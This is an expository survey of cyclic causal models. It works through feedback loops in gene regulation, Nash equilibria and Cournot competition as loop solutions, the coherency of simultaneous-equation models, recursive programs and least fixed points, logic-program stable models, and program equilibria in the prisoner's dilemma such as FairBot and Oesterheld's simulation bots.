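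Suppose that a hidden cause gives genes X and Y a correlation of 0.8, that each has variance 1, and that neither affects the other. The loop X = Y/2 + E1, Y = X/2 + E2 and the acyclic model Y = 0.8X + E2 both reproduce the correlation exactly. Knocking out either gene, which lowers it by one standard deviation, doesn't change the other. The loop predicts that the other gene falls by 0.5 in both cases, while the acyclic model predicts that Y falls by 0.8 when X is knocked out and that X doesn't change when Y is. With normal disturbances, the loop gives the knock-out cells a higher average log-likelihood than the acyclic model, by about 0.14 per cell, even though there is no real loop. The equations of Hyttinen and colleagues would give both effects as zero and attribute the correlation to a hidden cause. *NODAGS-Flow* and *SCOUT* assume that there are no hidden causes, and *SCOUT* leaves them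 to future work. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* drops the assumption.

Evidence for a loop would be better if knocking out X changed Y and knocking out Y changed X. Salehkaleybar uses this idea to find strongly connected components, since knocking out a gene generally changes the averages of the genes in its component and downstream of it, and no others. The method needs many cells. In simulations, its agreement with the true components was 0.66 with 500 samples and 0.88 with 10,000, where 1 is perfect. The melanoma screen targeted 249 genes and had at most about 230 to 350 cells per gene on average, depending on the condition.

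Two genes can each affect the other in knock-out experiments even if no cell contains a feedback loop. For example, if X regulates Y only in dividing cells and Y regulates X only in resting cells, knocking out either gene changes the other's average across all the cells. Measuring cells before they have settled is a further problem, because in Dash's bathtub simulation the learned graph depended on how long the system had had to settle.

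*Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* attributes loops between genes to leaving time out of the graph, which is how Bongers and colleagues explain loops in general. Sethuraman and colleagues argue that the evidence for feedback in gene regulation is strong, and that researchers with data from many interventions need not assume acyclicity just to limit the search. Mooij also reports evidence of feedback in measurements of signalling proteins, which a cyclic model described more accurately than an acyclic model of comparable complexity. To check that a particular loop operates within a cell, biologists would have to follow the response to a knock-out over time, which they cannot do with a single snapshot of each cell.

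## Competing firms: Nash equilibrium as the solution of a loop

Unlike a gene, which can respond only to a change that reaches it, a firm can also respond to what it expects a competitor to do. Game theory studies such decisions, whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

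### Best responses as structural equations

Suppose two firms each decide whether to open a shop in a small town. A firm that opens alone earns 3, each firm earns −1 if both open, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Let Y1 be 1 if firm 1 opens a shop and 0 if it stays out, and define Y2 in the same way for firm 2. A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given the other firm's choice. Here it should open if the other stays out, and stay out if the other opens:

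- Y1 = 1 − Y2
- Y2 = 1 − Y1

These equations form a cyclic SCM in which each firm's mechanism is its best response to the other's choice, so the solutions are the Nash equilibria. There are two, one in which only firm 1 opens and one in which only firm 2 does. An intervention on either firm leaves a single outcome. For example, do(Y1 = 1) gives Y2 = 0.

If firm 1 is instead a café chain that does well only beside another shop, it earns 3 by opening when firm 2 opens and −1 when it is alone. Its equation becomes Y1 = Y2. Firm 2 still wants the town to itself, so the two equations have no solution. Game theorists call this matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ.

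### Choosing at random

Matching pennies has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. Let a be the probability that the player who wants a match shows heads, and b the probability that the opponent does. That player's best choice is a = 1 if b is above 1/2 and a = 0 if b is below 1/2. At b = 1/2 they win half the time whatever they do, so every a from 0 to 1 is a best response. A mechanism in an SCM returns exactly one value, but the best response to b = 1/2 is a set of values.

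This also complicates the proof that an equilibrium exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set, such as a square, to itself. The best response jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to functions that return sets, provided that each set is non-empty and convex (it includes everything between any two of its members) and that the sets leave no gap where the function jumps. Here the best response at b = 1/2 includes every value from 0 to 1, which fills the gap. Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, and in 1951 he gave a proof from Brouwer's theorem.

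To use Brouwer's theorem, we can replace the best response with a continuous adjustment that comes to rest only at a best response. For matching pennies, the following equations work if we count any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1:

- a = a + b − 1/2
- b = b + 1/2 − a

If b is above 1/2, the first equation holds only at a = 1, as it should. The two equations have only one solution, a = b = 1/2. But each variable now has an arrow to itself, like the depth of the water tank, with the same effect on interventions. Setting a to 1/2, the value it already had, reduces the second equation to b = b, so the opponent's b can take any value.

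The shop game also has a third equilibrium, in which each firm opens with probability 3/4. If firm 2 opens with probability p, firm 1 expects to earn 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p from opening, which is zero at p = 3/4. In this equilibrium, both firms open 9/16 of the time, neither opens 1/16 of the time, and each firm earns zero on average.

In this equilibrium, firm 1's profits determine firm 2's probability p of opening, because firm 2 has to keep firm 1 indifferent. Suppose that the profit firm 1 makes when it is alone in the town rises from 3 to 9. Opening is then worth 9 − 10p to firm 1, so firm 2 opens with probability 9/10, while firm 1 still opens with probability 3/4. Similarly, in the causal ordering of the tank, the equation for the pressure determined the depth. The equilibrium is hard to believe as a forecast about real firms, since one would expect the firm with the larger profit to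 open more often.

*Equilibrium Causal Games* includes a version in which players choose better options more often, but not always. In the shop game, the equation for firm 1 becomes

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3 − 4·p2))),

and the equation for firm 2 is the same with p1 and p2 exchanged. The number λ measures how sharply a firm responds to a difference in profit. Each equation is now an ordinary function, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. A change in one firm's probability changes the other's by at most λ times as much, so if λ is below 1, the equations form a contraction and every perfect intervention has one outcome. At λ = 2, however, there are three solutions again. The probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.12 in one, the reverse in another, and 0.66 for both firms in the last. Smoothing the responses always restores existence, but it restores uniqueness only if the firms respond weakly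 to profit.

### Two counterfactuals in Cournot's model

In the model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose that two firms produce q1 and q2, and that each unit earns a margin (price minus cost) of 12 − q1 − q2. Unlike the buyers and sellers of the supply-and-demand model, who take the price as given, these firms know that their own output lowers it. Firm 1's profit, q1(12 − q1 − q2), is largest halfway between the two outputs at which it is zero, and the same is true for firm 2:

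- q1 = 6 − q2/2
- q2 = 6 − q1/2

In the only solution, each firm produces 4 units. The margin is then 4 per unit, so each firm earns 16. The determinant of I − B is 3/4, so the model is simple.

Under do(q1 = 6), firm 2's equation still holds and gives q2 = 3. The margin is 3 and firm 1 earns 18, which is more than the 16 it earns at equilibrium. This is consistent with Nash's definition, which requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its output while the other's stays at 4. If firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 still produces 4, the margin is 2 and firm 1 earns only 12. So Nash's test corresponds to the joint intervention do(q1 = 6, q2 = 4), which removes both equations.

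| Firm 1 produces | Its profit if firm 2 responds | Its profit if firm 2 stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 7 |

The middle column gives what firm 1 would earn if it committed to an output before firm 2 chose, and the best commitment is 6. If both firms picked their output from that column, each would produce 6 and the margin would be zero, so neither would earn anything.

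Which column applies depends on whether firm 2 learns of the change before it chooses. Let x be the output that firm 2 expects from firm 1, so that q2 = 6 − x/2. If firm 1 secretly produces 6, x is still 4 and firm 2 produces 4. If firm 1 announces its plan and firm 2 believes it, x becomes 6 and firm 2 produces 3. At equilibrium the expectation is correct, so the cyclic model writes q1 in place of x. This works as long as nobody deviates, but the model then cannot describe a secret change. The shop game has the same problem. In the equilibrium where firm 1 stays out, do(Y1 = 1) makes firm 2 leave the town and gives firm 1 a profit of 3, whereas under Nash's test firm 2 stays and firm 1 loses 1.

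The distinction matters to companies that run experiments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which concerns the auctions that place advertisements on web pages, mostly treats samples as independent trials, and so ignores how a change slowly affects user and advertiser satisfaction. Modelling several weeks of auctions together is practically impossible, so for those effects the paper assumes that the publisher changes a setting so slowly that the system stays at equilibrium. It then considers how the system would have performed if it had reached the new equilibrium before data collection began. In Cournot's model, suppose that extra demand raises the margin by 0.3 at every output. If both firms still produce 4, each earns 17.2. At the new equilibrium, both produce 4.1 and each earns 16.81.

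*Equilibrium Causal Games* considers this pair of equations with a known influence and an independent disturbance of equal variance for each output. Once the influences are known, the outputs have a correlation of −0.8, although an analyst who draws arrows only from each firm's own influence to its output would expect them to be independent. A regression of q2 on q1 in observational data also has a slope of −0.8, so it predicts that firm 2 produces 2.4 when firm 1 produces 6. Firm 2 actually produces 3 if it responds, and 4 if it doesn't know that firm 1 is producing 6.

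### When the equations have no solution or several

Economists who study shops in many towns can't know in advance that every town will have exactly one equilibrium. Ignoring sets of values with probability zero, Chesher and Rosen (2012), in *Simultaneous equations models for discrete outcomes*, call a model incoherent if it has no solution for some values of the exogenous variables, and incomplete if it has several solutions for some values. In their version of the shop game, firm 1 opens if s1 + δ1·Y2 > 0, where s1 is its profit when alone and δ1 is the effect of firm 2's presence on that profit. Firm 2's rule has the same form. In the original example, each firm's profit when alone is 3 and each effect is −4.

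If δ1 and δ2 have the same sign, there is always at least one solution and sometimes there are two. If both are −4, for example, there are two whenever s1 and s2 are both between 0 and 4. If the signs differ, as for the café chain and its neighbour, there are never two solutions but sometimes there is none. If s1 and s2 can take any value, the model has exactly one solution in every town only if δ1 or δ2 is zero, which removes the loop. This condition is much stricter than the one for a linear model, which has exactly one solution whenever the gain is not 1.

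Heckman (1977), in *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System*, had found a similar restriction. One of his examples is a market where the government pays subsidies if the price passes a threshold. In the market from the supply-and-demand section, with a threshold of 30, a subsidy to producers that lowers the price by 2 leaves no solution when the price without it would be 31, because the price is above the threshold without the subsidy and below it with the subsidy. A subsidy to consumers that raises the price by 2 allows two solutions when the price without it would be 29. Heckman showed that the probabilities of action and no action add up to less than 1 in the first case and more than 1 in the second. The model makes sense only if the policy has no net effect on the price that triggers it, though it may still change the quantity. Subsidies that raise supply and demand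 by the same amount meet this condition. The restriction depends on Heckman's assumption that the disturbances can take almost any value, so a government could still use a model that violates it if prices near the threshold never occurred.

Monfort, Gourieroux and Laffont (1980), in *Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a unique solution in models that are linear within each of several regimes. Cournot's model has this form if outputs can't be negative, because a firm then produces nothing when its rival makes more than 12. For the two firms' equations, the condition is that the determinant of I − B has the same sign in every regime. The determinant is 3/4 when both firms respond to each other and 1 otherwise, so the model has exactly one equilibrium.

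Now suppose the firms are fish farms that pollute each other's water, so that each unit of one farm's output lowers the other's margin by 3. Farm 1's best response becomes 6 − 1.5·q2, or zero if that is negative. The determinant is −1.25 when both farms respond and 1 otherwise, so the condition fails. There are three equilibria. In one, each farm produces 2.4 units, and in the other two, one farm produces 6 units and the other produces none.

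### What several equilibria leave to estimate

Economists used to avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by adding assumptions, such as a fixed probability for each equilibrium. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss instead studied the number of firms in a town, since the shop game has exactly one shop in both equilibria without random choices. Their approach works only if firms don't randomise, because the equilibrium with random choices can result in no shop, one shop or two.

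Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, showed that such assumptions aren't necessary. The shop model contains enough information to identify its parameters even if nobody knows how towns end up in one equilibrium or the other. Using the multiplicity also gives a more efficient estimator than earlier methods. (He published a correction in 2004, but it concerned the formula for the variance of one estimator.)

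For example, suppose that under some guess at the parameters, neither firm can open a shop in 10% of towns, both open in 10%, only firm 1 can open in 20%, only firm 2 can in 20%, and either firm could open, but not both, in the other 40%. The model then predicts that exactly 10% of towns have two shops and 10% have none. Firm 1 should be alone in between 20% and 60% of towns, depending on how the 40% divide between the firms. If firm 1 is alone in 70% of towns in the data, the guess is wrong. Chesher and Rosen derive such equalities and inequalities for a general class of models. The set of parameters that satisfy all of them may contain more than one value.

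Some interventions also have a definite result without a selection rule. If the town pays firm 1 a subsidy of 2 for opening, firm 1 earns 5 alone and 1 beside firm 2, so it always opens and firm 2 stays out. A subsidy of 0.5 leaves both original equilibria in place. It may still influence which firm opens, for example by making firm 1 seem the obvious one to do so, but the best responses don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

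Towns where the equations have no solution are harder to handle. Chesher and Rosen compare four ways to treat them, and the table applies each to the café chain and its neighbour. It uses guessed parameter values under which neither opens in 30% of towns and the equations have no solution in 20%.

| Towns with no solution | Towns with several solutions | Predicted share in which neither firm opens |
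|---|---|---|
| appear in the data with a note that no outcome occurred | any of the solutions may occur | 30% |
| never appear in the data | any of the solutions may occur | 37.5% |
| may have any outcome | any of the solutions may occur | 30% to 50% |
| never appear in the data | never appear in the data | 37.5% |

The treatment in the top row is rarely available, because a town where nobody opens a shop still has an outcome, which is no shops. Leaving out the towns with no solution amounts to the post-selection rule of Ferradini and colleagues, which is as hard to accept for towns as for markets. The treatment in the bottom row is worse, since it also leaves out every town that could support either shop but not both. Allowing any outcome assumes the least of the four, though we learn little about those towns from it. Chesher and Rosen also mention the option of using a more flexible definition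 of equilibrium. If the café chain and its neighbour may choose at random, they have an equilibrium in which the chain opens with probability 3/4 and the neighbour with probability 1/4.

### What an intervention on a game may change

Halbert White and Karim Chalak's settable systems, introduced in 2009, are one of several frameworks that extend the do-operator to games. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), these systems split each variable on which one can intervene into a "response" and a "setting". In Cournot's model, firm 2's response is the output it would choose, and its setting is the output that firm 1 faces. If someone changes firm 1's setting to 6, firm 2's response becomes 3 at once. Firm 1 earns 12 while firm 2's setting is still 4, and 18 once that setting also becomes 3. The model has a loop only if the modeller requires every setting to equal its response.

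*Reasoning about Causality in Games*, by Hammond and colleagues, uses mechanised graphs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines these as graphs in which every ordinary variable has a second variable attached, whose value sets the ordinary variable's mechanism. For a decision, the attached variable is the decision rule. In Cournot's model, the ordinary graph has arrows from both outputs to both profits, and no arrow between the outputs. The decision rules form a loop because each firm's best rule depends on the other's. The mechanised graph represents two counterfactuals. An intervention on firm 1's output alone does not change firm 2's rule, so firm 2 produces 4 and firm 1 earns 12. If the intervention is on firm 1's rule, firm 2 takes it into account, so firm 2 produces 3 and firm 1 earns 18.

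Hammond and colleagues also use their graphs to find subgames, the parts of a game that players can solve separately. Suppose that firm 2 sees firm 1's output before choosing its own. Its rule can now set a different output for each q1, and the rule 6 − q1/2 is best whatever firm 1 does. Firm 2's rule therefore no longer depends on firm 1's, so the loop between the rules disappears. Nash's definition alone still allows other equilibria. For example, firm 2 could threaten to produce 12 if firm 1 produces anything, and firm 1 would then stay out. Solving the subgame first excludes this equilibrium, because firm 2 would not want to carry out the threat.

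Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), use interventions on mechanisms to find out which parts of a system are agents. They regard something as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to different consequences of its actions. Suppose that one of the two producers is a factory that makes 4 units whatever happens. At the original equilibrium, it would be indistinguishable from a firm that maximises profit. If demand rises so that the margin is 15 − q1 − q2, two profit-maximising firms would each make 5. The factory would still make 4, and its competitor would make 5.5.

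*Equilibrium Causal Games* allows the widest range of interventions. An intervention can change an action, the payoffs, the list of players or the selection rule, and one then solves the new game.

| Edit | Example | New equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| action | firm 1 must produce 6 | outputs 6 and 3, profits 18 and 9 |
| payoff | firm 1 pays a tax of 3 per unit | outputs 2 and 5, profits 4 and 25 |
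| players | an identical third firm joins | 3 units and a profit of 9 each |
| selection rule | in the shop game, the town's only shop goes to firm 2 instead of firm 1 | firm 2 opens, firm 1 stays out |

Solving the game again doesn't guarantee that the firms will reach the new equilibrium. In a simple version of Cournot's model with any number of identical firms, each firm produces 6 units minus half of the others' combined output. If three firms start at 4 units each and all adjust at once, they move to 2, then back to 4, and so on forever. Their average output is 3, the equilibrium value, so the model passes Fisher's test. With four firms, the swings grow and the model fails the test.

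*Equilibrium Causal Games* counts an edit as well defined when the edited equations have exactly one solution for every loop. The selection rule then makes no difference, so editing it matters only in games like the shop game, where the equations have several solutions and the modeller must choose one. The paper also excludes three kinds of edit from its theorem on what data can identify: adding a player, changing the selection among several equilibria, and changing how steeply a player's payoff curves. Data on two firms contain no information about a third. As an example of the problem with curvature, suppose an economist observes only outputs, and firm 1's true profit is either q1(12 − q1 − q2) or twice that. Its best response is 6 − q2/2 in both cases, so the outputs can't distinguish them. But if a new regulation costs the firm q1², its best response becomes (12 − q2)/4 in the first case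 and (12 − q2)/3 in the second.

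## Programs that call each other

A program can find out what another program does by running it, whereas a firm can only estimate what its competitor will do. Two programs that run each other appear to form a loop like the one between two competing firms, but whether that loop is causal depends on what we count as a variable.

### One variable per call or one per function

Two functions that call each other can test whether a number is even. The function even returns true for 0 and odd(n − 1) for any other n. The function odd returns false for 0 and even(n − 1) for any other n. So even(3) calls odd(2), which calls even(1), which calls odd(0). The last call returns false, and each of the others then returns that value.

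If every call has its own variable, the equations are even(3) = odd(2), odd(2) = even(1), even(1) = odd(0) and odd(0) = false. This model is acyclic, as is the model of any program run that halts, because each call finishes before the call that made it.

If every function has one variable, whose value is the whole table of its results, then Even depends on Odd and Odd depends on Even, so the graph has a loop. If two guesses at the pair of tables agree on all numbers below n, the mechanisms turn them into tables that also agree on n. The mechanisms therefore at least halve the distance between two guesses, if that distance is defined as 1/2ⁿ, where n is the first number on which the guesses differ. This makes them a contraction, so there is exactly one solution, with or without a perfect intervention.

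The two models describe different actions. If a debugger forces the single result odd(2) to be true, then even(3), odd(4) and even(5) are also true. If a programmer instead replaces the function odd with a fixed table that is correct except for a "true" at 2, then even(3) is true, but odd(4) comes from the table and is false, so even(5) is false. In the model with one variable per function, the programmer's change is a perfect intervention on Odd, and the debugger's is a soft one.

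### Functions that never return

If f(x) returns g(x) and g(x) returns f(x), the equations f = g and g = f have two Boolean solutions, both true or both false, but a call to either program never returns. Giving each call its own variable doesn't determine the value either. The first call equals the second, the second equals the third, and so on, which is Peters and Halpern's infinite chain with its two solutions.

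Computer scientists handle such programs by adding a value, "undefined", for a call that never returns. They order the values by how much information they carry, so undefined lies below both true and false, while true and false are not comparable. A mechanism is monotone if extra information about its inputs never changes an answer it has already given. It is continuous if it is monotone and every finite part of its answer depends on only a finite part of its input. Every mechanism that a program can compute is continuous.

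A system of continuous mechanisms always has a solution, which we can find by setting every variable to undefined and applying all the mechanisms repeatedly. In the even(3) example, the first round gives odd(0) = false, the second gives even(1), the third odd(2) and the fourth even(3). The values this process reaches, possibly only in the limit, form the least fixed point, or least solution, which lies below every other solution. For f and g, every round leaves both undefined, which matches what happens when the code runs. The equation f = not f has no Boolean solution, and its least solution is also undefined.

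A perfect intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. Constants are continuous, so a least solution exists after every perfect intervention, and the rule of selecting the least solution always works. For example, do(f = true) gives g = true.

The least solution suits programs much better than markets. In Cournot's model, each firm's output is 6 minus half of the other's. Half of an undefined number is undefined, so the least solution gives neither output a value. Two functions written this way would call each other forever. But firms that start from some output and adjust it do reach the equilibrium.

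The rule also requires the modeller to decide what each mechanism does with an undefined input. For example, the expression 0 × g(x) equals 0 whatever number g returns, so an SCM would have no arrow from g. But most programming languages run g first, so if g never returns, neither does the expression.

### Composition survives and reversibility fails

If we count undefined as a value, the least solution gives each variable exactly one value after every intervention, and effectiveness holds by definition. Composition also holds. Suppose that W has the value w in the least solution. That solution still satisfies every equation after do(W = w), so the new least solution is below or equal to it. If we apply the original mechanisms repeatedly, starting from undefined, W never rises above w, and the other mechanisms are the same in both systems, so no variable rises above its value in the new solution.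 The original solution is therefore also below or equal to the new one, and the two are identical.

The programs f = g and g = f violate reversibility. Setting f to true makes g true, and setting g to true makes f true, so reversibility implies that f is true without any intervention, but f is undefined in that case. The weaker form of the axiom, which Halpern proves for all causal models, also fails because both interventions lead to the same assignment. So no set of structural equations has exactly these outcomes as its solutions. A GSEM can represent them because it lists outcomes directly.

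### Icard's simulation programs

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, goes further and makes the program itself the causal model. He remarks that structural equations "do not simulate; they describe". A program starts with some values for its variables, changes them as it runs, and halts with their final values. An intervention holds chosen variables fixed for the whole run, so instructions to change them have no effect.

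His main example concerns two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. Each looks once, sees nobody there, and sets off. Let A mean that Alf is in trouble, B and C that Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E that they intend to. All start at 0, and the program has four lines:

- if A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1
- if A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1
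- set B to the value of D
- set C to the value of E

Under do(A = 1), both neighbours, Bea and Cam, go. Under do(A = 1, B = 1), Cam sees Bea on her way and stays at home. This violates composition, because fixing B at the value it already takes under do(A = 1) changes C.

The causal graph of this program contains the loop B → E → C → D → B, although the program halts after four lines. If we read the lines as simultaneous equations, with D = 1 exactly when A = 1 and C = 0, and E = 1 exactly when A = 1 and B = 0, they have two solutions under do(A = 1). Exactly one neighbour helps in each solution. Both help when the program runs, so its result matches neither solution.

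Composition can fail even without a loop. Suppose a program sets C to the value of B and then sets B to 1, with both starting at 0. It ends with B = 1 and C = 0, but under do(B = 1) it ends with C = 1. Its graph has a single arrow, from B to C. Composition fails because the program reads B before changing it, so B has two different values during the run. In the least-solution account, a variable never changes once it has a defined value.

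Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, work out which principles hold for all such programs. They count "if A were true, B would be true" as correct if every run that halts under do(A) ends with B, so every such claim is correct when the program never halts under do(A). Very little of Halpern's system remains: fixed variables keep their values, and whatever follows logically from a program's results also holds. Programs without random or arbitrary choices satisfy one further axiom, that anything true at the end of one halting run is true at the end of all of them. Programs that always halt satisfy another, that anything true at the end of every halting run is true at the end of at least one.

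Reversibility fails even for very simple programs, such as the two lines "if Y = 1, set W to 1" and "if W = 1, set Y to 1" with both variables starting at 0. Fixing either variable at 1 makes the other 1, but without an intervention both stay at 0.

The logic is so weak because a program can detect an intervention. It can flip a variable, check whether the value changed, and flip it back. If the value didn't change, an intervention is holding the variable fixed. The program can then behave completely differently under each intervention, and Ibeling and Icard use this to construct a program for any consistent set of claims. Deciding whether some program satisfies a given set of claims is NP-complete, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a particular program satisfies a particular claim.

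The story of Bea and Cam is arguably ambiguous about time. Cam stays at home if Bea is on her way when he looks, but in the first story she goes only after he has looked. With a separate variable for each moment, composition holds again. Ibeling and Icard accept this, but think it excessive to require a time for every variable, especially in models whose inner workings nobody knows. For example, an image generator asked for a cityscape may draw blue sky and clouds, but if asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it may draw no clouds. This is a good reason to have the weak logic for opaque programs, but it gives little reason to doubt composition where the modeller can tell the two moments apart. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) restricts the programs to those whose variables follow a causal order, so that fixing a variable at its actual value changes nothing.

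Icard also considers programs that use random numbers. In one example, a tortoise moves one step each round, while a hare has a 1/4 probability of jumping between 1 and 7 steps. Their average speeds are equal, and the hare catches up with probability one. If the tortoise is even slightly faster, there is a positive probability that the hare never catches up and the program never halts. The probabilities of the final results then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the race goes on forever. In Heckman's model of subsidies, by contrast, such a shortfall meant that the model was inconsistent. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the logic to such programs.

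### Rules that support each other

Logic programs consist of rules such as "p if q and not r", and a statement counts as false unless some rule makes it true. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed the stable-model semantics for them in 1988. To test a proposed set of true statements, we delete every rule with a condition "not r" where r is in the set, and drop the "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is a stable model if the statements that follow from the remaining rules are exactly those in the set.

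The rule "p if not p" has no stable model. If we assume p is false, the rule becomes "p", which makes p true. If we assume p is true, we delete the rule, and nothing makes p true. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two stable models, one with only p true and one with only q true. The pair "p if q" and "q if p" has one stable model, in which both are false, because p can be derived only from q and q only from p.

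| Definitions | Solutions as equations | Least solution | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| even and odd | one | the same | the same |
| f = g, g = f | both true, or both false | both undefined | both false |
| f = not f | none | undefined | none |
| f = not g, g = not f | f true and g false, or the reverse | both undefined | the same two as for the equations |

The accounts differ only on loops that the intervention leaves intact. Under every account, setting f to true makes g true in the second row and false in the last.

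Stable models also satisfy composition and violate reversibility. The story of Ann, Bob and the party becomes the rules "Ann goes if Bob goes" and "Bob goes if Ann goes". In their only stable model, both stay at home, and adding the fact that Ann goes makes Bob go too. This works because people stay at home unless something makes them go out, but a market price has no such default value.

### Cooperating if the other program does

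In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can either take 1 for themselves (defect) or give 3 to the other (cooperate). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a program game.

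In the earliest cooperative equilibrium, which involves no recursion, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that this equilibrium is fragile, because one extra space in one program's code makes both programs defect.

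A more flexible program would cooperate if and only if the other does. Two such programs give the equations A = B and B = A, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection as solutions. If each simulates the other to find out what it does, neither halts. A time limit doesn't help much, because the simulated program can't finish its own simulation within the allowed steps, so each program does whatever it is set to do when time runs out. If the default is to defect, the two never cooperate with each other. If the default is to cooperate, a slow program that ends by defecting can exploit them.

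*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system for the whole numbers, that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other uses Löb's theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for any statement P, it also proves P.

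Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its own copy. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both copies cooperate. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different languages. If A and B are the statements that each cooperates with the other, then a proof of both would make both true, so by Löb's theorem both are provable.

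The equations A = B and B = A can't explain why the programs cooperate, since mutual defection also satisfies them. The outcome depends on the form of the rule. A program that defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, gives the same equations, but by the same argument it defects against its copy.

Provability also removes the case with no solution. If a program defects when the other cooperates, and otherwise cooperates, then against its copy it would have to cooperate exactly when it defects. Suppose instead that it defects only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Against its copy, the statement that it cooperates is then equivalent to the statement that no proof of its cooperation exists. This is Gödel's example of a true statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove, so the program finds no proof and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues rely on a general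 theorem that if a statement refers to itself only through its own provability, the definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. PrudentBot, from the same paper, also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects before it cooperates. For this second proof it uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, and defects against the program that always cooperates. A program of this type can't treat FairBot and the unconditional cooperator differently if its choice depends only on how the other program treats it, because both provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot therefore has to check what the other program would do against a different opponent, much as a researcher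 learns about a mechanism by intervening on its inputs.

Each FairBot's action depends on both programs' code, but neither action causes the other, because each program works out its answer separately. If someone overrides one FairBot's output to make it defect, the other still cooperates, but if someone replaces the first FairBot's code with a program that always defects, the other defects. Cournot's model had the same two cases, a secret change of output and one that the rival learns about in advance. Simulation doesn't create a causal loop between the actions either, because each program runs a copy of the other.

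### Cooperating with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to make simulation halt. His program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If a and b are the two programs' probabilities of cooperating, then

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

The gain around this loop is (1 − ε)², which is less than 1, and the only solution is a = b = 1. When the code runs, each program in the chain of simulations has probability ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and each of the others copies it.

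With ε = 0, every pair of equal probabilities solves the equations. With a small positive ε, the only solution is mutual cooperation. If the program defected with probability ε instead, the only solution would be a = b = 0. The unconditional action serves as the base case, like the answer for 0 in even and odd.

To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability q. That program receives 3 whenever Oesterheld's program cooperates and another 1 whenever it defects itself, so its expected payoff is 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + 1 − q. This increases with q as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.15 on average, while one that always cooperates earns 3.

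In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) asks how different kinds of program do against each other. Löb's theorem also shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. Suppose it is provable that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot whatever its random numbers are. Then FairBot cooperates, and so does the simulating program, whether it copies FairBot or acts at once. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in practice it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though one can still simulate it.

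### Three or more programs

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why the method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average when ε = 0.05, so the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this but leaves out necessary information.

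In one example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If both cooperate, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 defects, he gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes him. Defecting is unprofitable for him only if player 3 also defects in response and player 1 punishes him, which leaves him with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and finds that she defects, player 1 can't tell whether she defected first or in response to player 2. If player 1 then punishes player 3, player 2 still gets 11.

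Their solution is a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at every smaller count, by removing numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on. It then chooses its action from the whole simulated history, so player 1 can tell who defected first. Every call has a smaller count than the call that made it, as in even(3) and odd(2), so the simulations always end.

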